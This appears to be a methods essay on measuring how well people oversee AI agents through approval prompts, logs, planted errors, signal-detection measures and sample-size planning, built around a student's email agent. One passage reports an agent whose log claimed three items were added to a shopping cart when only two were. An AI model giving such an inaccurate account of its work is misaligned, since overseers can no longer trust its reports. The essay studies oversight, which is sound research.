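The student might connect her own inbox during a busy week of term and press "allow" four seconds after the agent shows her a draft email to her professor. She may have read the draft quickly, trusted the agent, or been late for class. Researchers can't tell which from the button press alone, so they need several records of the same decision.

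### What to record

Software on the student's computer can log most of what she does without storing the text of her emails. For example, it can record that she changed the recipient without storing the old or new name.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | How willing she feels to depend on the agent | She may be rating how well it writes |
| Approvals and refusals | What she let the agent do | She may refuse an action because it is dangerous, badly timed or just unnecessary |
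| Time on each prompt | Whether she had time to read it | She may have spent a long pause on the phone |
| Opening the source file | Whether she compared the action with the evidence | She may already know the facts |
| Edits before sending | What she noticed and cared enough to fix | She may polish the tone and miss a wrong date |
| Interruptions | That she was watching at that moment | She may have changed her mind about the task |
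| Changes to permission settings | What she lets the agent do without asking | After one change, later actions may leave no decisions to record |

Permission settings affect the other measures. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Researchers who report an approval rate should therefore also report how many actions ran without a prompt.

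Reading an agent's account of its work is different from checking the work. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart on the website contained only two of them. A study that counted reading the log as checking would have scored this participant as careful.

More activity doesn't necessarily mean more oversight. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Typing speed and cursor distance didn't distinguish the two groups. Those who fixed the defect also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish the groups either,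 and eye movements didn't reliably. Studies in people's homes may therefore lose little by leaving out these measurements, since few participants would want to wear smart glasses while reading their mail.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item questionnaire that measures trust in automation, and a three-item version. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The three-item version, which is short enough to repeat every week, also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

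Researchers can also ask participants how thoroughly they checked, as long as they compare each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. Sixteen people in the Python experiment caught one silent defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the task where they caught the defect. But people who generally rated their checking high didn't check more than people who rated it low.

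### Why researchers need both attitudes and behaviour

Trust scores predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' trust ratings and how often they followed an AI's recommendations was .425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed little trust in AI but relied on it heavily. In Yan's simulated day, people who wrote their own rules felt about as much in control as the others, although they let more overreach through.

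Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed that users can rate the worse design more highly. Participants looked at photographs of meals with help from a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. The AI explained its answer either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognized.

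In one experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide about meals. This was a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the task a system is meant to help with. They trusted the AI slightly more when it showed similar meals than when it showed ingredients (3.55 versus 3.40 out of 5), and 62% preferred the similar meals. In another experiment, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice. The 65 who saw explanations trusted the ingredient lists more (3.68 versus 3.44), and 63% preferred them. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals.

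A designer who relied on trust ratings from the more realistic task would therefore have chosen the explanation that let more errors through. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI's answers required people to study the explanations, which they could ignore when judging the meals. The same problem could affect a study that asks people to evaluate an agent's emails instead of using the agent to send their own.

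People can also be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of invented work emails and asked which email in each pair they would rather have an AI help with. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no detectable relationship with their 750 choices. Only effort was clearly related to those choices (a rank correlation of 0.60).

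Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. With only 16 emails, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of urgency. A rule based on people's stated priorities predicted 57.7% of choices and one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%, but the researchers had derived the second rule from the same choices. All the choices were also hypothetical, so the study compares two things people said and doesn't record how they handle their own mail.

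The study still gives researchers a reason to check a student's explanation. If she says she skips the preview only when she is in a hurry, they can use the log to see whether she also skips it on quiet days. They have to ask her about motives the log doesn't record, such as finding previews condescending.

### Finding out which actions were wrong

To judge whether someone supervised an agent well, researchers have to know which of its actions were mistakes. With invented files they decide this themselves, but in a real inbox they may not know whether a meeting is on Thursday or Friday, or whether a student wanted an email to sound so apologetic. There are three main methods for finding out, and they fail in different ways.

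One option is to plant errors, so that researchers know the right answer. The agent might propose a calendar entry with the wrong day, and the software would restore the right day whatever the student decided. But an error has to be minor to be safe, and a student who notices a minor error may reasonably let it pass. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed one participant who noticed a real error and considered the result acceptable anyway. The rate at which people catch planted errors may therefore not show how often they would catch serious ones.

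Planted errors can also change how carefully participants check the agent's later work. If an agent takes 200 actions in a month and gets 4 wrong, replacing 10 correct actions with planted errors more than triples the error rate. In the Python experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the other three. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but people who have just learned what they missed are likely to look harder. It is safer to plant one or two errors per person, recruit more people, and reveal the errors only at the end. Researchers should state in the consent form that they may alter some of the agent's actions.

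Another method is to have the student review the agent's actions later and mark the ones she didn't want. She knows her own wishes best, and the errors are ones the agent actually made. But she may miss a mistake in the review for the same reason she missed it the first time. Suppose the agent writes 20 wrong emails and she stops 10 of them. If she recognizes only 5 of the others in the review, the researchers will think she caught 10 out of 15, or 67%, when the true figure is 50%.

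Her standards may also have changed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often changed their idea of a correct result while the agent was working. By the time of the review, the student may also know that her professor was annoyed, which can make an email she was happy with look like an obvious mistake. Researchers can reduce these problems by holding the review within a day and hiding her original decision and any replies. They should include the actions she refused, since some were probably fine.

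Reasons are harder to recover than judgements, although the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In the study by Lai and colleagues, urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons people gave while choosing and in 66% of their reflections afterwards, but the reflections each mentioned nearly three times as many themes. As a share of all themes mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to 24%.

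The remaining method is to ask someone else who knows the material, such as the student's partner on a group project. The partner can spot a wrong date that the student missed twice. But the partner has to read her messages, which she may not want, and can judge facts more easily than what she wants. Yan distinguishes between what a task requires and what the user prefers. A trip to the airport may require the agent to pay for a ride, yet the traveller may still want it to ask first. Someone checking the trip could confirm that it needed a ride but would have to guess whether the traveller wanted to be asked. Even the traveller's own preferences may be unstable. In Yan's simulation with a prompt for every action, what happened matched the preferences people had stated beforehand only about 75% of the time.

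Comparing the results of two methods can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If the student finds 12 wrong actions in her review, her partner finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. They found 14 between them, so about one is still missing. This calculation, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two people search independently. Subtle errors are hard for both of them to find, so the true total is probably higher than 15.

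### Hits and false alarms

If researchers know which actions were wrong, they can calculate two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a person refuses. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of acceptable actions that they refuse. Someone who refuses everything has a perfect hit rate, so neither rate means much without the other.

Signal detection theory converts them into numbers for sensitivity and the response criterion, the two possible reasons for missed targets in the visual-search research. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI. It assumes that each prompt gives the user some impression of danger. Dangerous prompts give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and she refuses whenever the impression passes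 her personal threshold. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A *d′* of 0 means a person can't tell dangerous actions from safe ones at all. A positive *c* means she is reluctant to refuse.

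Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, can serve as an example. If we assume that they also refused 3% of harmless commands, *z*(0.136) is −1.10 and *z*(0.03) is −1.88. Their *d′* is then −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78, and *c* is 1.49. The testers would have some ability to recognize danger and a strong reluctance to refuse. Other assumptions about the false-alarm rate lead to very different conclusions from the same hit rate:

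| Assumed false-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 | People recognize danger fairly well but almost never refuse |
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 | They recognize some danger and rarely refuse |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 | They recognize little danger and rarely refuse |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 | They refuse at random |

A hit rate alone therefore can't distinguish inattention from leniency, and the two need different remedies. A clearer prompt might help a tester who clicks without reading, but it would do little for one who sees the danger and allows it anyway.

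The refusal rate in everyday use of Claude Code is not a valid source for the 3%, because the formulas require both rates to come from the same people, working under the same conditions with the same threshold. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have refused ordinary commands more or less often than everyday users do. The everyday rate also isn't a false-alarm rate, because it includes refusals of commands that really were dangerous. The 0.78 is only an illustration, not a finding about the testers.

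Hossain and colleagues measured how often the same people refused unsafe and safe requests. With the shortest approval prompt, volunteers refused 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of safe ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.26 and a *c* of 0.75. With the prompt arranged around consequences, they refused 75.8% and 14.2%, for a *d′* of 1.77 and a *c* of 0.19. The fuller prompt seems to have helped people recognize unsafe requests (higher *d′*) and made them more willing to refuse (lower *c*). These values combine everyone's decisions, which hides differences between people. In daily life, where unsafe requests are rarer, *c* would probably be higher.

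Even when both rates are known, *d′* and *c* can suggest the wrong explanation. A user might read only 15% of her prompts and approve the rest unseen. Of the prompts she reads, she refuses 90% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the harmless ones. Her overall refusal rates are then 13.5% and 0.45%, so her *d′* is about 1.5 and her *c* about 1.9. She appears to read carefully but be reluctant to refuse, when in fact she judges well but seldom reads. The time she spent on each prompt and the files she opened would show that she approved most prompts without reading them.

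Another difficulty with real files is that each person may see only one or two planted errors. Someone who catches them all has a hit rate of 100%, which makes *z* infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, and likewise 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of harmless actions. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction. But someone who approved everything, including 2 planted errors and 40 harmless actions, would then get a *d′* of 1.28, entirely because of the correction. With so few errors per person, researchers should estimate sensitivity for whole groups, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people.

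### How long to observe

A first session shows how people react to an agent they don't know and which prompts confuse them. The first few weeks show how they adjust, including which permissions they change and what they do after a mistake. To learn how well prompts protect people in the long run, researchers have to continue the study until answering prompts is routine.

The number of prompts is a better guide to this point than the number of weeks. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers had largely stopped refusing dangerous commands. A student who answers five prompts a day reaches 50 in ten days, while one who answers one a day takes about seven weeks. Fifty isn't an exact threshold, and there may be no clear turning point. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for sudden shifts in approval rates in AI code review and found that a straight line fitted the trend well.

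Permission settings can take longer to stabilize. Anthropic says the share of users with a written rule for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A month-long study would miss many of these changes, so researchers could collect the settings again after three or six months, even if they stop recording everything else.

Watching one group for longer doesn't show how much of a design's benefit has worn off, because the agent, the tasks and the time of year also change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) divides a tool's effect at any time into the immediate effect it would have on people who had just received it and a habituation effect from having used it before.

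Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning people to get email previews from week 1, only in week 8, or never. Suppose that in week 8 these groups catch 45%, 60% and 40% of wrong emails. Previews then initially raise the catch rate by 20 points, but seven weeks of use remove 15 of them. Habituation can also change which decisions people leave to the tool. The student might keep reading emails to her professor but ignore previews of emails to her classmates, so researchers should analyze the two kinds of email separately.

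### Diaries, questions in the moment, and being watched

A diary can record events away from the screen that logs miss, such as a puzzled reply from the professor in the corridor. The student could spend two minutes each evening writing down anything the agent did that surprised her, that she had to correct, or that she wished she had stopped. She will leave out errors she never noticed, and probably most of her routine approvals, so a diary is a poor way to count either.

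Experience sampling, which Malkin and Egelman used to study browser warnings, means asking people short questions during everyday life, close to the event. In a study of an agent, the software might choose one approval in twenty at random and ask the student what she looked at before deciding. Random selection matters because asking only after refusals would miss the approvals she barely noticed making. The wording matters too, because a student who is asked "Did you check the date?" learns what to check next time.

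Any of these methods can change the behaviour it is meant to record. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people, most of them graduate students, do the meal task in person while thinking aloud. Most people who did the same task silently online had preferred the explanations with ingredient lists, but eight of the 11 preferred those with similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people analyse explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. The sample is too small to be sure, but thinking aloud is standard in studies of agents, including the first one by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and people rarely do it when handling their own email.

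Researchers can measure part of this effect by asking questions of a random half of the participants and logging everyone's behaviour in the same way. If those who get questions open the source file for 40% of drafts and the others for 25%, the questions are making people check more, and the lower figure is the better estimate of everyday behaviour. It may still be too high, because the people who get no questions have also agreed to be logged.

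## A worked study design, and how to judge a finished study

Pochampally and colleagues call a study with students' real files and deadlines "a clear next step" for their work. Such a study could test whether people catch a larger or smaller share of wrong and unwanted emails when an agent works on their own files. The result would help readers interpret experiments that use invented files.

### Four groups

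Each participant supervises an agent as it writes 20 drafts in one session. Half the participants work with their own mailbox and half with an invented one. Ten drafts are emails to other people, and ten are notes to the mailbox's owner, such as a reminder about a deadline. One draft contains a planted error, placed at random in either an email or a note. This makes four groups, which differ in whose mailbox the agent uses and in whether anyone else would see the error.

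Crossing the two factors helps explain any difference between owners and strangers. A student who knows her own timetable should spot a wrong day in a note as easily as in an email to her professor, but only the email could embarrass her. If owners do better than strangers only with emails, the risk of embarrassment is a more likely reason than familiarity.

A note is also easier to correct than an email, so this design can't separate the effect of visibility to others from the effect of irreversibility. Pochampally and colleagues suggest varying those two properties independently while holding stakes constant, which would require more groups.

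Each person works with only one kind of mailbox, because someone who has just supervised the assistant in her own mailbox might treat an invented one as a game. METR considered a similar change to its productivity trials, in which each developer would use AI for every task or for none. It expected developers to hold back fewer tasks under this design, but it also expected selective participation to get worse and the comparison to be less precise.

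### Recruiting people and matching the files

The researchers recruit students from several departments who send at least ten emails a week. Before the random assignment, everyone connects a mailbox and agrees to work with either kind of file. Everyone receives the same pay, whether or not they catch errors. The researchers record how many people they invited, how many refused, and at which step.

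To match the invented files to participants' own, software on each participant's computer counts the messages in the mailbox, the words in a typical draft, and the messages someone would have to open to check a fact. It sends the researchers only these counts. If a typical draft has 90 words and a meeting's date appears two messages earlier, the invented mailbox should have drafts and threads of about the same length, along with a realistic number of newsletters.

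The same program plants the errors in both kinds of mailbox by changing the day of a meeting or attaching an older version of a file. In a pilot study, the researchers tell people that an invented draft contains an error and ask them to find it. If many can't find it, the error is too hard.

Matching shouldn't remove the owners' knowledge of their files, which is part of what the study is testing. The study therefore measures the combined effect of knowing the files, having private information in them and having something to lose. A fifth group could use invented files based on each participant's real courses and colleagues, to show how much familiarity matters when there are no real consequences.

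### Four weeks of drafts

| Time | Drafts to approve | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 20 | 1 |
| The next three weeks, at home | 60 | 0 |
| Final session, in week 4 | 20 | 1 |

By the final session, each person has answered 80 approval prompts. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands once they had answered 50.

The planted error appears at a random position between the 6th and 20th drafts, so participants are used to the task before they see it. Half the participants get the wrong day first and the wrong attachment in week 4, and the others get them in the opposite order. Otherwise, if the second error were harder to spot, the result could look like declining attention. Anyone whose first error was in an email also gets the second in an email.

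In all four groups, the software holds approved messages for an hour. For people using their own mailbox, it then restores the correct day or attachment and sends the message. Participants can send anything urgent themselves. The consent form explains the delay and says that the software may alter some drafts. Knowing this may make people more relaxed or more suspicious than they would be at home, but everyone receives the same information.

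The main measure is whether a participant refuses the planted draft or corrects its error when she first sees it. The software also records refusals of ordinary drafts, time spent on each draft, and whether the participant opens the message that a draft is based on. Participants fill in a short trust questionnaire after both sessions. At the end, the researchers reveal the planted errors and ask whether participants had noticed them.

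Unwanted emails need a separate measure. The day after each session, people using their own mailbox review the ordinary drafts and mark any they didn't want to send. Strangers can't judge what a fictional person would want to send, so the researchers should report this result only for owners.

They should also report the agent's version and permission settings. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* recommends that agent evaluations record the conditions an agent ran under alongside its score.

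The researchers set the stopping rules before they begin:

- A participant's sessions stop if the agent opens an excluded folder or tries to contact someone who isn't on the agreed list.
- The whole study pauses if an altered draft reaches a recipient, and restarts only with the ethics board's approval.
- The study doesn't end early because the results look good. If researchers test the results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the difference is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

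### How many people the study needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a gap as large as the one at the warning page in the banking experiment, where 63% of role-players and 36% of people using their own accounts entered their passwords. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

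*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two expected rates, and *p̄* is their average. The first square root describes how much chance variation to expect if there is no real difference, and the second describes how much to expect if there is one. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%. The number 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%.

With the exact rates, 22/35 and 8/22, the top of the fraction is about 3.84 and the bottom is 0.0702. Dividing gives 54.7, which rounds up to 55 people per group, or 110 in total. Schechter and colleagues had 35 role-players and 22 people using their own accounts at this stage. With groups of that size, a comparison of the rates would detect a real gap this large only about half the time.

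Choosing a sample size based on the gap they found is risky, because its confidence interval ran from about 1 to 52 points. Hickey and colleagues recommend basing it on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed, so detecting a gap of 13 points would require about 230 people per group.

The study also tests whether owning the files has a larger effect for emails than for notes. Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction. If owners catch 39 points more errors than strangers in emails and 13 points more in notes, the average effect is 26 points and the interaction is also 26 points (39 − 13).

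The interaction is harder to detect because it is the difference between two effects, each estimated from only half the participants. If *N* people take part in equal groups and *v* is the variance of one decision, the average effect has a variance of 4*v*/*N* and the interaction has a variance of 16*v*/*N*. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, or 440 in total. *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain*, a report on a medical trial, cites the same rule.

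| Effect to detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 26 points | 110 |
| Interaction of 52 points | 110 |
| Interaction of 26 points | 440 |
| Interaction of 13 points | 1,760 |

A study needs no extra people to detect an interaction twice as large as the average effect, as *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention* also notes. The interaction would be that large if owning the files made a difference of 52 points for emails and none for notes. But an effect that large is unlikely, so the study should plan for 440 people.

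If 15% of participants may leave before week 4, the researchers should recruit 440 / 0.85, or 518 people. The extra recruits make up for the number who leave but don't correct any bias, such as when the busiest people are the most likely to leave. Researchers who can't run such a large study could plant errors only in emails and drop the question about notes. They would then need 110 people, or 130 if they allow for the same dropout rate.

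### Why 1,000 decisions are fewer than they look

A person who reads one draft carefully probably reads the next one carefully too, so her second decision adds less information than a decision by someone new. Recruiting only 50 people and counting 20 decisions from each may therefore save less money than it seems to. Medical researchers have the same problem when they sample several patients from each doctor's practice.

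The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one person's decisions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each person always decides the same way. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula for the design effect, the factor by which this similarity increases the sample a study needs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

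Here *m* is the number of decisions per person. With 20 decisions and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 1,000 decisions by 50 people carry as much information as about 208 independent decisions (1,000 / 4.8).

If participants refuse 10% of drafts, the correct margin of error is about 4 points, but treating each decision, rather than each participant, as independent gives about 2. This mistake alone can make a difference between two groups appear statistically significant.

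Giving the same 50 people 40 drafts each would raise the effective number of independent decisions only from 208 to 227, while recruiting 50 more people would raise it to 417. With an ICC of 0.2, each person counts as at most five independent decisions, however many drafts they see.

This formula applies to overall averages and to comparisons between different people. When researchers test whether people refuse more emails than notes, each person serves as her own comparison, and similarity among her decisions can make the result more precise.

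In the proposed study, each participant sees one planted error per session, so the main comparison in each session has one decision per person and needs no correction for repeated decisions by the same person. The rates for ordinary drafts do need that correction. Sometimes readers can't make it themselves. For example, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* reports percentages of Reddit posts, and a few prolific users could have written many of them.

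### How to read the results

| Result | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Owners catch more errors in both emails and notes | They know the facts, care more, or both | Whether they also refuse more correct drafts |
| Owners catch more errors only in emails | They worry about what other people will see | Whether the interaction itself is significant |
| Owners catch fewer errors | They skim familiar material or are in a hurry | Time per draft and whether they opened the source |
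| Almost everyone, or almost no one, catches the error | The error was too easy or too hard to reveal a difference | What people said they had noticed |
| Owners catch more errors at first but fewer in week 4 | Their attention declined faster | Who left the study before week 4 |

If the effect is significant for emails but not for notes, that alone doesn't show that the two effects differ. An effect of 20 points might just reach significance and one of 17 points just miss it. The researchers have to test the difference between the two effects.

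How much a result of "no difference" rules out depends on the width of the confidence interval. With 220 people using each kind of mailbox and catch rates near 50%, the interval extends about 9 points either way. If the owners' catch rate is 2 points higher than the strangers', the true gap could be from about −7 to 11 points. That would rule out a gap of 26 points but not one of 10. With only 55 people using each kind, the interval would run from about −17 to 21 points, which rules out very little.

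The interval for the interaction is twice as wide, about 19 points either way even with 440 people. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* warns that a non-significant result from a low-power test is not strong evidence against an interaction.

Researchers who want to claim that invented files work as well as real ones should decide in advance the largest gap they would ignore. If they choose 10 points, the whole confidence interval has to lie between −10 and 10. With 440 people, that happens only if the observed gap is less than 1 point, so a study designed to show equivalence needs a larger sample.

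Equal catch rates can also have different causes. Suppose both groups stop half of the planted errors, but 70% of strangers say they noticed the error and only 50% of owners do. Some strangers would have seen the mistake and let it pass, while owners stopped nearly everything they noticed. The study with invented files would then match the owners' catch rate without matching their behavior, and the rates might differ on another task.

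### Using a few real mailboxes to correct many invented ones

Studies with real mailboxes are expensive, so researchers may want to run a large study with invented ones and correct its results using a small number of real ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a statistical method for problems of this kind. Researchers collect an approximate measurement for a large sample, and both the approximate and the accurate measurement for a smaller one. They then use the average difference between the two measurements in the smaller sample to correct the result from the large one. The approximate measurement is usually a machine-learning model's prediction, but here it could be a person's behaviour with invented files.

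Suppose 900 people use only an invented mailbox and open the source message for 30% of drafts. Another 100 people use both an invented mailbox and their own, in random order. They open the source for 34% of drafts in the invented mailbox and 46% in their own. The correction is 12 points, so the estimate for real mailboxes is 30 + 12 = 42%. The 100 people alone would have given 46%, but they seem to have been slightly more careful than average, since they opened the source for 34% of drafts in the invented mailbox and the larger group did so for 30%.

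*PPI++* (2023) notes that when the cheap measurements are inaccurate, the correction can also make the confidence interval wider than it would be without them. It proposes a tuned version that relies on the cheap measurements only as far as they help. The gain in precision depends on how closely people's behaviour in the two mailboxes correlates. The table shows how many people with real mailboxes would provide the same precision without any invented data, assuming that behaviour varies equally in both settings.

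| Correlation between the two mailboxes | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 58 people | 104 people |
| 0.50 | 90 people | 129 people |
| 0.83 | 225 people | 267 people |

With a correlation of 0.20, the simple correction would be worse than ignoring the 900 people, and the tuned correction would barely help. One planted error in each mailbox would produce about that correlation if two decisions by the same person have an ICC of 0.2. Averages over 20 decisions are much more stable and could reach a correlation of 0.83 if the same people tend to be careful in both settings. The method therefore works better for habits that researchers can observe on every draft, such as opening the source, than for whether someone catches a single planted error. In the example, the tuned correction would make three-quarters of the 4-point adjustment and give an estimate of 43%.

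*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method assumes the two samples come from the same population. A sample of people who volunteer to connect their mailboxes doesn't meet this condition. The researchers should instead choose 100 people at random from everyone in the study and invite them to use both invented documents and their own files. If 40 refuse, the correction describes only the 60 who agreed, and the refusals may bias the estimate.

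Both samples also need the same invented task, the same agent and the same rate of errors. A correction from a first session may be wrong by week 4, and a correction for email may not apply to calendars. For very small samples, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* recommends computing intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, because the usual approximation becomes unreliable.

Researchers also need to plan both sample sizes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that treating cheap measurements as if they were accurate makes studies too small. The four-group study can't supply the correction by itself, because nobody in it uses both kinds of mailbox.

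### A checklist for published studies

Few published studies will pass every item in this checklist, and few need to, because the items that matter depend on the study's claim. The percentages in the last column are invented.

| Item | Warning sign | Wording the evidence would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The title refers to "users" and "AI agents", but the study tested one agent with one group | "Students objected when this agent sent email without a preview" |
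| Data | The authors call the files realistic but don't compare them with real ones | "With invented files, participants approved 40% of wrong emails" |
| Loss | A task counts as high-stakes only because its description says so | "Participants trusted the agent as much on a task we described as high-stakes" |
| Familiarity | Participants had ten minutes to learn files that an owner would know well | "People new to the files missed 60% of wrong dates" |
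| Error rate | Half of the agent's actions were wrong, and the authors apply the miss rate to everyday use | "When half of the requests were unsafe, people approved a quarter of the unsafe ones" |
| Repetition | A 20-minute session supports a claim about lasting protection | "The preview helped in a first session" |
| Who refused | The paper reports only how many people finished | "Among the 60 of 140 people who agreed to connect their mailbox, most read every draft" |
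| Measure | A trust rating stands in for checking, or the catch rate appears without the rate of false alarms | "Participants trusted the new design more, but we did not test whether they caught more errors" |
| Sponsor | The company that sells the product designed the test, and nobody else has repeated it | "In the company's own test, the new mode blocked more dangerous commands" |

The OpenClaw experiment has a problem with the first item. Pochampally and colleagues argue that the broader population would probably want at least as much confirmation as their participants did, because computer science students are unusually comfortable with AI. This is plausible, but people who know less about agents might also worry less about what an agent can do. The experiment shows that these students objected, but researchers still need to test other groups.

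In judging Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, what matters most is what it measured and who sponsored it. Anthropic was testing its own classifier, which blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Chance can't explain a difference that large. But Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command.

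In a test Anthropic commissioned of its own product, the classifier blocked far more of the clearly dangerous commands than paid testers did. The experiment alone doesn't show that the classifier is safer than a programmer reviewing commands in her own project.
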